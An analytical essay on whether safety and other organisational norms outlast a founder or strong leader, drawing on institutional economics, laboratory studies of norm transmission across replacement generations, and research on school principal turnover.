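The freeholders' right began as a promise in Henry I's coronation oath in 1100 and became part of the ordinary law. The East India Company's charter gave one group of merchants privileges that their competitors lacked, yet the company kept trading under many later monarchs. Charlemagne had earlier granted abbeys revenues and tax exemptions in perpetuity, on terms that differed between abbeys. The duty to call councils named no particular pope, but it lapsed within decades.

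A founder could let every engineer halt a launch and back each of them equally. If this depends on the founder's own decisions, it may end the day the founder leaves, even though it is fair. The company could also give one launch-safety officer a power that nobody else has and make the post hard for a chief executive to abolish, much as a US statute protects the head of the Navy's reactor programme. That arrangement treats people unequally but may last much longer. A board that wants its safety norm to survive therefore shouldn't assume that a fair rule will last.

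Equal treatment can still help a rule to last. North and Wallis point out that people who hold identical rights have a common interest in defending them, because a judgment against one becomes a precedent against all. A successor who takes away engineers' power to halt a launch faces more opposition if all 400 engineers have it than if the founder gave it only to three trusted ones. But each of the 400 may leave the others to defend it, the same problem that Elliott and colleagues found with the effort people put into a culture.

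### Rules that are enforced but not always followed

*Organizations not Atoms* (Wallis, 2022) describes a default rule as one that someone will enforce if a party to a dispute asks, but that people are otherwise free to ignore. On building sites where Wallis once worked, union rules said that carpenters drove nails and labourers did not. Labourers still carried hammers, and carpenters often asked them to drive nails. Nobody regarded this as breaking the rule, which mattered only if the two disagreed. The union would then side with the carpenter. A default rule means that each new pair need not argue about who is in charge, and can divide the work however suits them.

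An engineer's right to halt a launch can have an effect even when nobody invokes it. In a normal week the engineer points out a fault and the launch director has it repaired, without either of them mentioning the manual. The director listens partly because he knows she could stop the countdown. A fall in the number of halts after the founder leaves therefore doesn't prove that the norm has weakened. Engineers may have become more afraid to call a halt, or directors may be fixing faults sooner. An observer can tell which only by seeing what happens when someone invokes the rule.

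Wallis also asks why the building firm didn't adopt the nail rule as its own. He described a case to his wife in which the labourer was popular and the carpenter was a jerk. Before he had finished, she replied that the foreman should rule against the carpenter and get rid of him. Wallis concludes that people inside a firm bend rules to suit their relationships, which makes the rules less predictable. A union is further from these relationships, so it can enforce the rule more evenly, provided it doesn't favour its own senior members.

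Wallis (2022) argues in *An Alternative Institutional Approach to Rules, Organizations, and Development* that impersonal default rules help to explain modern economic and political development. Such rules were rare until recently. Before 1850, about three quarters of the laws that the British Parliament and American state legislatures passed applied to named people, organisations or places, according to Wallis. In 1851 Indiana became the first state to require general laws for a list of purposes, including the creation of corporations.

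A default rule protects only people who are in a position to complain. If the engineer and the launch director both want to go home, neither will invoke the right to halt, and the people living under the flight path don't know there is anything to object to. For some hazards, the company needs a rule that people must follow whether or not anyone objects, such as one requiring a pressure test before every launch.

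### Why people near the end of their careers cooperate

North notes that cooperation is hard to sustain when players know the game will end. Every career ends, so it may seem surprising that organisations can rely on people close to retirement. Two economists offered explanations for this that don't require loyalty or conscience.

In 1990, David Kreps treated a reputation as belonging to the firm. An owner about to retire will never deal with customers again, but she can sell the firm, and buyers pay more for a name that customers trust. Suppose she can save £5 million in her last year by skipping inspections. If buyers find out before the sale, they will pay £20 million less for the firm. She makes more money by continuing the inspections if the chance of discovery is above 5 ÷ 20, or 25%.

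This works well for a restaurant, where customers notice bad food the same evening. It works less well for safety, because skipped inspections may cause no accident for ten years. It also depends on the person in charge having a stake in the firm's future value. A hired chief executive whose bonus depends on this year's profit may receive part of the £5 million and lose none of the £20 million.

Jacques Crémer's 1986 explanation relies on the overlap between generations. In a simple example, a team has one junior, one mid-career and one senior engineer, each of whom moves up a stage every few years and leaves after the senior stage. Checking work carefully takes 3 units of effort and gives each member of the team, including the checker, a benefit worth 2 units, so nobody would check for that benefit alone. But suppose that the junior and mid-career engineers are expected to check, the senior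 one doesn't have to, and everyone stops checking if the junior or mid-career engineer shirks.

If the mid-career engineer checks, she gets 4 − 3 = 1 now and 4 later, as the senior engineer, from the work of the two people below her, for a total of 5. If she shirks, she gets 2 now from the junior engineer's checking and nothing later. So she checks, although she has only one stage left. New people keep arriving, so the team never reaches a last round, and the arrangement can continue indefinitely even though every member leaves.

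The norm fails if members expect it to end. Suppose the founder will retire before the next stage, and the mid-career engineer thinks the norm has a chance p of surviving. Checking is now worth 1 + 4p to her and shirking is still worth 2, so if p is below 25% she stops checking before the founder leaves. Lamoreaux and Wallis (2017), in *Introduction to "Organizations, Civil Society, and the Roots of Development"*, describe the same danger in any organisation held together only by its members' own interests. If members foresee a time when someone will gain too little from cooperating, they expect that person to defect, and cooperation may unravel before then.

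In Crémer's model, senior members shirk in their final stage because nobody can punish them afterwards. This is also a problem for safety, since in a real company these may be the people with the authority to overrule a halt. The model assumes that colleagues can see who is shirking, but it is harder to tell that someone inspected carelessly than that they were absent.

### Do these ideas apply to a single company?

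A chief executive is more constrained than a Roman emperor, because a company operates under laws that it didn't make. Courts will enforce its debts and contracts whoever runs it. Lamoreaux and Wallis observe that even groups that look informal rely on such outside enforcement. One of the two researchers ran a football league for six- to nine-year-olds, and the club that organised it insured him against liability because an angry parent could sue.

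But most safety norms don't bind a successor the way a debt does. A new chief executive must still repay a bank loan the company took out under its founder, but can often rewrite the launch manual without anyone being able to sue. A company may therefore be perpetually lived as far as its bank is concerned, while its engineers are like someone whose agreement with an emperor may not bind the next one. The theory is most useful here for directing attention to which promises an outsider can enforce.

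Other parts of the theory apply less well to companies. Companies have no armies, and a chief executive's control of budgets and dismissals is only loosely similar to control of an army. Companies also lack one of the main forces that sustains impersonal rules in democracies. Wallis argues that large political parties support equal rules because each expects to lose an election eventually and wants to be able to compete again. A company seldom has an organised opposition waiting to return to power, and a chief executive who weakens a safety rule will probably have left by the time anyone needs it.

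Applying this evidence to an organisation's safety norms is also risky. *Violence and Social Orders* describes its history as illustration rather than a conclusive test, and Wallis's account of why firms bend their own rules rests largely on his time as a labourer and on a hypothetical example about a foreman. His reasoning does suggest putting enforcement outside the company's own relationships, with a union or regulator, or in a trust or charter like those some founders have set up.

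### Can formal rules work without informal support?

North himself gives reason to doubt that a formal rule will do much on its own. He distinguishes formal rules, such as constitutions and property rights, from informal constraints, such as customs, taboos and codes of conduct. After independence, Latin American countries adopted constitutions that drew on that of the United States, but none of their attempts at federal government worked, and one country after another returned to centralised control. The former Spanish colonies had inherited a central bureaucracy, whereas the former British colonies already had habits of local self-government. On this view, if a founder writes the right to halt launches into a charter, people may still not dare to use it after the founder leaves.

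Researchers disagree partly because they define "formal" differently. Some call a rule formal if it is written down, others only if a court could enforce it. Under the stricter definition, much of a company's safety manual is informal, so the manual's failure after a founder leaves would be little evidence of what an enforceable rule could have done.

Formal rules need informal support, but a default rule can work even when most people ignore it, as long as someone is willing to invoke it and an enforcer outside the dispute will back them. People also need less courage to invoke it when they have protection that a successor can't withdraw, as the engineer with the cracked fuel tank did. The rule still fails if nobody is willing to invoke it first, or if the enforcer shares the successor's priorities.

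This reply is convincing for hazards that somebody notices and worries about, but weaker where engineers have stopped seeing a fault as a fault, because then no one has an objection to raise. A new engineer can't learn which valve readings should alarm her from a written right to object. She has to learn that from colleagues, and after enough years none of them will have worked under the founder.

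## How does a norm reach people who never worked under the leader?

Suppose the rocket company's founder retired ten years ago and an engineer joins today. Most of her colleagues also joined after the founder left. Whether she halts a launch over an odd valve reading will depend largely on what she sees them do, and they learned what to do from the people before them. Psychologists have simulated this process on a small scale in the laboratory by replacing a group's members one at a time until no original members are left.

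### Replacing a group one person at a time

A still point of light in a completely dark room seems to move. This illusion, called the autokinetic effect, is useful for studying norms because people have nothing to measure the movement against and so rely on each other's estimates. In a 1961 experiment by Jacobs and Campbell, people left to themselves judged that the light moved about 4 inches. In other groups, the researchers planted collaborators who said it moved 15 or 16 inches.

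MacNeil and Sherif's *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* describes the version of Jacobs and Campbell's experiment with the most collaborators. Three collaborators sat with one genuine participant. After each round of estimates, a new participant replaced a collaborator, so the fourth group had no collaborators and later newcomers learned from people who had been newcomers themselves. Jacobs and Campbell thought that such a strong start might create a tradition that never faded. Some exaggeration survived for several replacements after the last collaborator left, but the estimates fell sharply towards 4 inches, and the number of collaborators made little clear difference.

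Part of their explanation was that each newcomer gave estimates a little closer to the untaught norm than the people they learned from did. These small losses add up, so a norm can fade without anyone deciding to abandon it. If each newcomer keeps 80% of the difference between the taught norm and the untaught one, the share left after n replacements is 0.8^n, which is 41% after four and 11% after ten. Even if each keeps 95%, only 60% is left after ten.

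MacNeil and Sherif suspected that Jacobs and Campbell had asked too much of their participants. Estimates of 15 or 16 inches were far from what people saw, and they covered an oddly narrow range. People who haven't been taught a norm usually give estimates spread over about 7 inches. In MacNeil and Sherif's experiment, the collaborators also spread their estimates over 7 inches, from 9 to 15 in some groups and from 15 to 21 in others. The participants were teenage boys who didn't know each other, sitting in groups of four, and each called out 30 estimates between replacements.

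| Group | Taught 9–15 inches: average estimate | Share within that range | Taught 15–21 inches: average estimate | Share within that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last group with a collaborator | 11.8 | 97% | 16.9 | 79% |
| First group without one | 11.2 | 91% | 15.9 | 63% |
| First group in which nobody had met one | 9.9 | 72% | 8.2 | 5% |
| Last group, four replacements later | 7.3 | 27% | 6.5 | 2% |

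The first group without a collaborator still had three members who had sat beside one, and all three had to be replaced before the group had no direct contact with a collaborator. By then, groups taught the moderate norm still mostly followed it, while those taught the extreme norm had mostly dropped it. Groups taught no norm averaged about 4.75 inches, so persistence at that point was (9.9 − 4.75) ÷ (11.8 − 4.75), or 73%, for the moderate norm and 28% for the extreme one. By the last group, it had fallen to 36% and 14%.

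These last figures may be noise. MacNeil and Sherif ran only two sets of groups for each norm, and by the end the differences between the taught and untaught groups were no longer statistically significant. They also sat participants twice as far from the light as Jacobs and Campbell had. The light seems to move more freely from farther away, so the wider range may not be the only reason their norms lasted longer.

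### What newcomers would do if nobody taught them

MacNeil and Sherif call a norm arbitrary to the extent that it differs from what a group would settle on today if nobody passed on the old way. A norm can therefore become more arbitrary without changing, because conditions change. Before the Second World War, enlisted men in the US Army addressed officers in the third person, asking whether "the lieutenant" wanted his coffee. Long-serving soldiers taught the custom to the first conscripts with some success, but a year into the war it had almost disappeared. Huge numbers of civilians had joined, and an enlisted man now had a better chance of becoming an officer.

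A strict safety norm can become arbitrary in the same way. If the norm prevents accidents, newcomers will rarely see the reason for it. An engineer who has only seen successful launches may think it superstitious to halt one over a slightly odd valve reading, though it makes sense to a colleague who once saw a valve fail.

People also drop norms that take a lot of effort. In a 1971 experiment by Weick and Gilfillan, which MacNeil and Sherif describe, three men each chose a number from 0 to 10 without communicating, and the numbers had to add up to a target. At least 25 procedures would work. The experimenters assigned one to each group and taught it to every newcomer over 11 generations. Groups with an easy procedure kept it throughout, although other procedures were just as easy. Groups with a difficult one had switched to something easier by the fourth generation.

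People dropped the difficult procedures even though every newcomer had received the instructions. A company that gives every new engineer the safety manual may have the same problem if following it takes a lot of work. It would probably do better to make the careful action easy, as the launch director does by asking "go" or "no go".

### What an office adds

Zucker (1977), in *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence*, tested whether people hold on to a norm more firmly when it seems to belong to an organisation. Some participants learned a judgement from someone presented as just another person. Others were told that the situation was an organisation, or that the other person held an office in it. As the situation became more institutional, successive generations of participants took up the judgement more uniformly, kept to it more, and were more resistant to a later attempt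 to change it.

In a later review, Zucker (1987) described an institutional pattern of action as one that people treat as a rule or a plain fact, and that is part of a formal structure not tied to particular people. Economists have a similar idea of an impersonal rule, but they emphasise enforcement. In Zucker's experiment, the setting alone made a difference even though participants had no careers at stake. A new engineer may therefore be more likely to copy a halt if she hears that the launch-safety officer always calls one for this reading than if she hears that the founder used to. It is less clear whether a title would have the same effect if she might lose a promotion by copying the halt.

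### When two groups merge

Newcomers sometimes arrive in large numbers with their own habits, as when one company buys another. Weber and Camerer, in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, created a simple version of this with students at two American universities. Each "firm" was two students, a manager and an employee, with the same 16 photographs of offices. The manager described eight of them in a set order, and the employee had to pick them out as fast as possible.

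The pairs soon developed a private shorthand. One pair began by describing three people, their clothes and the charts on their computers, and ended up saying "PowerPoint". Another pair called the same photograph "Guy hunching". Average times fell from 249 seconds in the first round to 48 in the twentieth. Weber and Camerer then merged pairs of firms, so that one manager had to direct both a familiar employee and one from the other firm. The average rose to 130 seconds, and the familiar employee slowed down too. The average was 52 seconds over the last five rounds before the merger, and still 61 over the last five of the ten rounds after it. Groups that had three members from the start were no slower than pairs, so the extra person didn't cause the slowdown.

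Before the merger, 33 of the 43 students predicted faster times than the merged firms achieved. Afterwards, they tended to blame each other. Employees from the acquired firm had rated their old manager's competence 6.7 out of 9, but rated the new manager's 4.8. Members of the acquiring firm recognised that the newcomer had a harder job, but the employees among them rated the newcomer as less competent than the manager they already knew.

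In a company, a safety warning can fail in the same way. An engineer from the acquired firm may report that a valve is "sticky". Her old colleagues would have taken that as a reason to halt, but her new launch director may hear a minor complaint. If he then decides her firm trained careless people, he may listen to her even less. Weber and Camerer's students all wanted the same result and only had to learn each other's words. Two companies that disagree about how much delay a doubtful valve justifies would probably take longer to recover. Weber and Camerer also ask whether a culture can survive once all the original employees have gone, but their experiment didn't test this.

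### Leaders who live on in memory

Participants in the light experiments knew almost nothing about the collaborators except the numbers they called out, whereas people in a real company hear stories about a former leader and may owe him favours. Bednar and Brown, in *Organizational Ghosts*, studied two American book printers, Edwards Brothers and Malloy, as they were merging. They spent 21 days on site and interviewed 20 current employees from each firm, asking them to mark their firm's defining moments and people on a blank timeline.

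Employees named 62 former members of Edwards Brothers and 44 of Malloy, but only one person at each firm came up in every interview. Martin "Marty" Edwards had been chief executive of Edwards Brothers for 18 years and had since died. Herb Upton had run Malloy for almost 40 years and had retired 15 years earlier. Neither man had founded his firm. Bednar and Brown call them organisational ghosts, former members whom people still see as embodying what the organisation stands for.

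Some reminders were accidental, such as Upton's office, which nobody had taken over. Both men's sons had succeeded them and kept up some of their habits. John Edwards still walked through the plant and talked to people, and Malloy's executives drove modest cars as Upton had. Malloy also put up life-size cardboard cut-outs of Upton holding the latest results, smiling if they were good and stern if they were bad.

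Employees described imagining what Upton or Edwards would have thought of a decision. According to Bednar and Brown, these imagined encounters held people to the company's values and made decisions seem legitimate. They also gave people reasons to look down on other styles of leadership.

An engineer might likewise halt a launch because she imagines that the founder would have approved, but a remembered founder can't protect her promotion.

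Most of this influence seems to have been on people who had known the two men. One Malloy employee said Upton's legacy was with "the older crowd", and that he was still practically president to people with 15 or more years at the firm, but less so to newer staff. Malloy's customer-service staff had worked there for more than 25 years on average. At Edwards Brothers, an employee expected Marty to remain head of the family until nobody there remembered him. The merged company closed after six years, so nobody can now check what reached the next generation of staff.

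Bednar and Brown also focused on the two best-remembered leaders, which makes lasting influence look more common than it is. Employees rarely mentioned Marty's brother Joe, who had been chief executive too.

Newcomers may learn a norm better from procedures than from other people's memories of the leader. Bednar and Brown cite research by Trice and Beyer on two organisations concerned with alcoholism. At Alcoholics Anonymous, the founder's values were so embedded in the procedures that his death hardly affected the organisation's work. At the National Council on Alcoholism, a successor diluted and confused the founder's influence, and the organisation fell into conflict. New members of Alcoholics Anonymous could learn the founder's way of doing things by attending, even if nobody told them about him.

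### Opposite lessons from the same leader

Meziani and colleagues found that people on both sides of a proposed change can invoke the same dead founder. Neither side has to invent anything. Suppose someone at Edwards Brothers had wanted to buy an expensive guard for a printing press. She could have argued that Marty put people's health first, recalling that he had skin cancer and scolded a manager for coming to work sunburned. An opponent could have replied that Marty would have been angry to see $40 spent on a painting. Marty's son and the manager told Bednar and Brown these stories, and both stories may well be accurate.

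A company can reduce this freedom by recording particular decisions. If the records describe a launch that the founder halted over the same kind of valve, and the customer he lost by doing so, a successor will find it harder to claim that the founder cared about safety but would still have launched today. The successor can still argue that circumstances have changed, but has to explain how.

### Why harmful norms can last

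People can pass on a bad norm as faithfully as a good one. In the dark room, every estimate of how far the light moved was wrong, because it never moved. MacNeil and Sherif give English spelling as an example of an awkward convention that has persisted for centuries. Norman-French scribes shaped much of it by writing English words according to French rules.

Affection for a leader can also make his faults harder to correct. One employee said Marty thought that people could ask questions about a job but probably didn't need to. Another recalled him throwing a thick binder at a man in a meeting, yet colleagues still described him as caring and like a grandfather. Bednar and Brown didn't test whether his dislike of questions outlasted him, and one employee thought his son was more open. But where the work is dangerous, a habit of not asking questions could be disastrous, and a new leader who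 tried to change it might have to overcome the staff's loyalty to a predecessor they loved.

Careless norms may also need less teaching than careful ones. In MacNeil and Sherif's experiment, the norm that groups formed without the experimenters' collaborators passed from one generation to the next with little change. Engineers with a deadline may similarly settle on skipping a tedious check if left alone. Newcomers could work out that shortcut without being taught, so a founder would have to keep teaching the check.

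Newcomers rely most on their colleagues when the evidence is unclear. MacNeil and Sherif contrast the moving light with an experiment by Solomon Asch, in which people compared the lengths of lines and could easily see the right answer. Even when everyone else agreed on a wrong answer, only about 37% of judgements showed any social influence. A hairline crack in a fuel tank is often more like the light, because an engineer may not be able to tell by looking whether it is dangerous. If her colleagues treat such cracks as unimportant, she will probably learn to do the same.

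### Cost and risk in the laboratory

A participant in the dark room lost nothing by calling out 12 inches instead of 4, but an engineer who halts a launch may lose a great deal. Weber and Camerer paid their students in a way that rewarded the shared convention. Each student earned $1 minus a deduction for time, so a round of 250 seconds paid about 17 cents and one of 50 seconds paid about 83. Everyone could see at once that the shorthand worked. The burden of following a safety norm comes first, and people can't see the accidents it prevents.

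Weick and Gilfillan's difficult procedures come closest to a norm that is burdensome to follow, and people soon dropped them. They were right to do so, because an easier procedure did the same job. An engineer who drops a pressure test also saves effort, but she may be removing the only check that would have caught a crack. No group in these experiments could suffer a disaster from abandoning its norm, so we can't infer from the results whether fear of a disaster would have kept the norm going, or whether that fear would have faded after enough years without one.

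Real organisations have some advantages over laboratory groups in passing on norms. They can hire people who already care about safety and promote those who act on it, whereas MacNeil and Sherif assigned their teenage participants at random. MacNeil and Sherif also concede that their task, guessing how far a light had moved, hardly involved the participants personally. They note that political and religious attitudes can last for generations, even after circumstances have made them harmful. An engineer's pride in careful work may be closer to those attitudes than to the participants' guesses.

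The pace at which newcomers arrive matters too. MacNeil and Sherif replaced one member of a four-person group at a time, so each newcomer joined three people who already knew the norm. If a company doubles in size every year for three years, at most one in eight of its employees will have been there before the growth began. Most of its new engineers would learn when to halt a launch from people who had recently arrived.

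## What happens in schools after a strong head leaves?

Every year a school's oldest pupils leave and new ones arrive who have to learn how people behave there. Schools also change leaders often. About 18% of US principals (heads) leave their posts each year, according to Education Research Report's *The Impacts of Principal Turnover* (2019). Education authorities test pupils every year, and some also survey teachers, so researchers can follow hundreds of similar schools through a change of head, which they couldn't do with rocket companies.

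Researchers have the most data on exam results, but these are a poor stand-in for a safety norm. Discipline is closer, because a teacher who steps in to stop a fight in the corridor takes on trouble she could have avoided, and she is more likely to do it if she expects the head to back her.

### Test scores after a change of principal

In a study summarised by Education Research Report, Brendan Bartanen, Jason Grissom and Laura Rogers used statewide records from Missouri and Tennessee and found that achievement fell by 0.03 standard deviations, on average, in the year after a principal left. That would move a student in the middle of a ranking of 100 down by about one place, so the typical change of principal does little damage to scores.

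But a typical change of principal isn't the loss of a strong leader. FutureEd's *The Impacts of Principal Turnover* notes that scores fell most when principals moved to another school or were promoted. The researchers found no later harm after demotions, and some signs of benefit. According to The Wallace Foundation, they suggest that districts may demote principals to replace them with better ones, while other exits may follow a worsening atmosphere in the school. So principals' departures, like chief executives', aren't random, and an average across good and bad principals probably understates what a school loses when a good one leaves.

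Part of the loss seems to come from the successor being new to the job, since an experienced replacement could largely make up for it. Scores can also recover: earlier research by Miller found that in North Carolina they fell after principals left but were back to average within five years. Levin and Bradley's *Understanding and Addressing Principal Turnover* reports that the link between turnover and falling results is stronger in poor, low-achieving schools.

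### Discipline and trust

In *The Impact of Principal Attrition and Replacement on Indicators of School Quality*, Winters, Kisida and Cho (2021) studied teachers' opinions of their schools as well as test scores. They used New York City records from 2006 to 2018, and separated new principals who had already worked at the school, as a teacher or assistant principal, from those who hadn't. They compared each school's results in a new principal's first five years with its results in years when the principal had been there longer, adjusting for citywide changes. They also checked whether schools were already getting worse in the three years before each change of principal.

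| Outcome | After hiring an outsider | After promoting an insider |
|---|---|---|
| Order and discipline, as rated by teachers | Down 0.21 | No clear change |
| Trust between teachers and principal | Down 0.19 | No clear change |
| The principal's leadership and vision | Down 0.27 | No clear change |
| Share of teachers leaving | Up in the second year | No clear change |
| Pupils' progress in tests | Down | Down by a similar amount |

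The figures are in standard deviations between schools. If a school in the middle of the city's range fell by 0.21 on order and discipline, about 8% of schools would overtake it. The ratings recovered over the next few years.

New York's teachers seem to have stayed confident about order and trust in their schools when the new principal was someone they knew. Test scores fell whoever took over, which puzzled Winters and colleagues, because researchers usually assume that principals affect learning mainly through the school's working environment. A fall in test scores therefore doesn't show that discipline has slipped.

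The ratings record teachers' opinions. A teacher who missed the old principal might report less order even if pupils were behaving just as before. Winters and colleagues point out that teachers also left in greater numbers after an outsider arrived, so the ratings probably reflected how they really felt. A more serious problem is that the schools that hired outsiders already had less order and trust before the change, and may have had no good internal candidate, so we can't conclude that they would have done better by promoting someone.

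The recovery in teachers' ratings also may not mean that the old norms lasted. Suppose the old principal expected teachers to talk to pupils who misbehaved, and the new one expects them to send those pupils home. After three years, teachers may rate order as highly as before, even though the old norm is gone.

Attendance would be a better measure, since it records what pupils do. According to the dissertation *Essays in Principal Improvement, Quality, and Turnover*, principals in Tennessee affect attendance at least as much as achievement. That makes attendance a promising measure of a former principal's influence, but the finding doesn't show how long that influence lasts.

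### Surgeons and architects

*The one type of leader who can turn around a failing school* (Hill, Mellon and colleagues, Harvard Business Review, 2016) is the best-known study of how English heads affect their schools after leaving. It covers 411 heads of 160 academies, which are state-funded schools run independently of local government, and divides heads into five types. All the schools had gone into remedial measures after inspections by Ofsted, England's school inspectorate. Alex Hill and Liz Mellon describe the types in an article for Duke CE.

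| Type of head | What they did | What happened after they left |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Removed weak pupils and moved the best teachers to the exam year | Exam results collapsed |
| Soldier | Cut support staff and made everyone work harder | Costs went back up |
| Accountant | Found new income | The school was richer, with the same results |
| Philosopher | Debated and celebrated teaching | Little had changed |
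| Architect | Redesigned the school, starting with behaviour | Results continued to improve |

The surgeons' results fell because they had moved the best teachers from the 14-year-olds to the 16-year-olds, who were about to take GCSEs, the main exams for English pupils. This improved that year's results, but two years later the younger group sat the same exams after two years of weaker teaching. By then the surgeon had usually gone. The school hadn't lost a good norm in that case, because the head never established one. He had improved early results in a way that harmed later ones, like the owner who skips inspections before selling her firm.

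Earlier work on the same 160 academies gives figures for 21 heads of this sort. In Schools Week, McInerney's *Superheads* reported that results rose by an average of 9% for each year a "superhead" was in charge, then fell by an average of 6% when the superhead left. The fall was 9% if the superhead had stayed for three years or more, as one would expect if more year groups had gone without good teachers. All 21 excluded badly behaved pupils, and 18 kept weak pupils out of exams altogether. The schools then spent a total of £11.8 million on consultants to repair the damage.

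These figures show a smaller fall than the word "collapse" suggests. If results start at 100 and rise by 9% a year for two years, they reach about 119. A 6% fall then takes them to about 112, which keeps roughly 60% of the gain. Results went on declining for up to three more years, which would have reduced that share. Some of the original gain also came from changing who sat the exams, not from better education.

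Only 62 of the 411 heads were architects, according to a follow-up article by Hill, Mellon and colleagues (2017) in *Research*. The architects typically kept pupils from age 5 to 18, so that good behaviour could start early, and tried to involve parents who distrusted the school. Their results took about three years to improve, but 90% of them came close to dismissal at the end of their second year because exam results hadn't risen fast enough for their governors. Patience matters for safety too, since the benefits of careful maintenance can also take years to appear.

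Many schools adopted "zero tolerance" discipline policies, but *How to turn around a failing school* (Hill, Mellon and colleagues, 2016) reports that the early benefit didn't last and that pupils in some schools rioted. Teaching badly behaved pupils separately within the school, and returning them to ordinary classes once they improved, worked better over time. The paper doesn't link these outcomes to particular heads leaving, so it shows at most that harsh enforcement can fail even without a change of leader.

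### How far to trust the 411-heads study

The study was widely publicised and then heavily criticised, mostly because the researchers hadn't published their method. In TES's *Is 'architect vs surgeon' school leadership research too good to be true?*, Becky Allen, director of the research group Education Datalab, said that without a full academic paper it was hard to understand what they had done with their data. She said she would be surprised if they had overcome the practical and ethical problems of collecting so much of it without significant funding. Some large academy trusts, which would account for many of the eligible schools, told the magazine that their academies hadn't taken part. How neatly the heads fell into five groups worried Christian Bokhove, who studies mathematics education, because social scientists rarely find such clear divisions.

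Hill replied that the aim was to help schools. He said the Harvard Business Review doesn't discuss method, but its editors had seen 20 pages of data. He also said that general government money for management research had paid for the work, and that the team had interviewed all 411 heads face to face several times. Two of the researchers collected the data and the other two tested the categories. He said the clear grouping had shocked the team too. He didn't know whether the sample was representative, and he wouldn't comment on the trusts because the study wasn't meant to name and shame anyone. The team promised to publish more details after one of them met the education department's chief scientific adviser.

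FFT Education Datalab checked the study's claim that a head's old teaching subject predicts what kind of leader they become. Hill and colleagues had reported that 85% of surgeons came from physical education or religious studies, and 68% of architects from history or economics. Datalab identified school leaders in the government's 2010 workforce census and calculated how fast GCSE results changed during and after each one's time at the school. Heads' subjects explained almost none of the variation in either period, even when Datalab left out schools that Ofsted rated good or outstanding. Heads who had spent longer outside teaching did not get better results either. The study had also put surgeons' average pay at £150,000, but only about 45 secondary heads in England earned more than that in 2015.

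Datalab called its own analysis "quick and dirty", and could identify a subject for only about two thirds of heads. In TES's *‘You can’t say only one type of head is truly effective’* (2017), Mellon objected that the analysis was "starting at our ending", because her team had looked at results first, then at what heads did, and only then at their backgrounds. She has a point, because even if most surgeons once taught PE, most former PE teachers could be another type of head, and surgeons' results could still fall after they left. Datalab's analysis is a good reason not to choose a head by subject, but it doesn't test what happens when a surgeon leaves.

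However, Mellon's defence points to a different weakness in the study. If the team began with results and then grouped the heads, it isn't surprising that the groups had different results. The 2017 article introduces the architects as the heads who "sustainably transformed a school", so they are successful partly by definition. David Waldman's labels for charismatic leaders have the same problem.

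The data also covered little time after the architects left. It ran for seven to nine years from 2007, according to TES, and 80% of the best leaders stayed for more than five. If an architect took over at the start and stayed for six years, there would be at most three years of later results to examine. Hill and Laker's *We are rewarding the wrong school leaders* describes a three-year follow-up, but this hardly supports the claim that the schools went on improving "long after" the architects had gone.

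The architects, too, may owe some of their success to removing difficult pupils. They expelled fewer than 3%, which Hill and colleagues present as restraint. But in Staufenberg's *Superhead researchers reveal 9 indicators of a successful 'turnaround' headteacher*, Steve Munby, an education consultant, says this was very high compared with a national average of 0.5%.

The study by Hill and colleagues is therefore useful mainly as a warning that leaders can produce good figures by neglecting whatever won't be measured until they have gone. This would be worth checking for even without their study. We can't use the study to estimate how common such leaders are, or what share of a good head's norms survives.

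### How Lord Byron High School became ordinary

A much longer study, *The Sharp Edge of Educational Change* (Fink, 2014), followed a single school for 25 years. Lord Byron High School, a pseudonym, opened in Ontario in 1970 as an experiment and drew 7,000 visitors in its first three years. Fink had been one of its original teachers, then its assistant principal for a year and later its supervisor at the district office. He interviewed more than 70 current and former staff, including every principal, and searched the school's records.

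The founding principal, Ward Bond, had a year to plan the school and hired most of the staff himself. He appointed far fewer department heads than other schools had and gave the staff a large say in decisions. Teachers spent 66% of their time in class, compared with 60% elsewhere in the region, and the money this saved paid for assistants and training. The school also had a distinctive norm about discipline. One teacher recalled that when pupils did something wrong, Bond would say to "pick them up, dust them off and start them out again" instead of throwing them out.

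By the time Fink wrote about it, Lord Byron looked much like any other secondary school. He calls this gradual loss of innovation the "attrition of change" and attributes it to tradition, nostalgia and a wish for certainty. The exaggerated estimates in Jacobs and Campbell's dark-room experiment also faded gradually.

Part of the arrangement seems to have depended on Bond personally. He kept a balance between the school's administrators, the council of department heads and the staff as a whole. Under later principals, each of these groups claimed at some point to have the final say on policy. If the school had a rule about who decided, not everyone accepted it after Bond left.

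The school also lost staff because of its success. In its first five years, Lord Byron's staff produced two directors of education, three superintendents, ten principals and four assistant principals. Most of these 19 people led in Bond's style, so his norms may have spread through the district while the school was losing the people best able to teach them. The same could happen to a company whose safety engineers are in demand elsewhere, and a study of that company alone would miss the spread of its norms to other organisations.

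The effect of Bond's own style is less clear. *Leadership Succession* (Hargreaves, 2005) uses him as an example of a charismatic leader who left after three years and whose successors could never match his legend. Hargreaves argues that such leaders often persuade staff to believe in the leader's mystical qualities rather than in themselves. But a teacher interviewed by Fink remembered a quiet man who "tended to make leaders rather than followers", and the list of promotions supports her account.

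Lord Byron was also one of only three schools that Hargreaves credits with grooming an assistant principal to carry on the principal's vision, but it still became ordinary. Having a prepared successor may have delayed the decline, but more successions followed. The school had four principals in its first 14 years and another four in the latest five.

We can't tell how much of this Bond could have prevented by staying. Lord Byron opened during a progressive period in Ontario's schools, and Fink had no similar school whose founder stayed to compare it with. He notes that new schools in Canada, Britain and the United States often go through the same cycle, from experiment to exhaustion to convention. Fink's personal involvement helped him get frank answers and check them, but someone who was there for the exciting early years may see a greater decline afterwards than an outsider would.

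### Reforms that disappeared within months

Lord Byron was one of eight Canadian and American high schools in a larger project, for which Hargreaves and his colleagues did more than 250 interviews. Hargreaves and Fink (2003) write in *Sustaining Leadership* that the first signs of decline in model schools often appear when the founding principal or a critical mass of early leaders leaves.

The founding principal of Blue Mountain, another innovative school, planned for his departure from the outset. He looked across the district for somebody who understood the school's purpose, and after four years his assistant principal, Linda White, took over. She kept his emphasis on relationships and said that any detours would be brief. Hargreaves found such planned continuity only in the most innovative schools and in isolated cases elsewhere. Districts usually moved successful principals to rescue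 other schools and gave much less thought to who would replace them.

Talisman Park was one of the schools that lost a principal this way. Charmaine Watson had moved major decisions from powerful department heads to the whole staff, though a small but influential group resisted. The district then transferred her abruptly, and her successor, Ivor Megson, relied on the department heads to carry out new government reforms. Her work unravelled within months. Because the reforms arrived at the same time as Megson, Watson might also have had to make concessions if she had stayed, but the department heads had been waiting to take back their old role.

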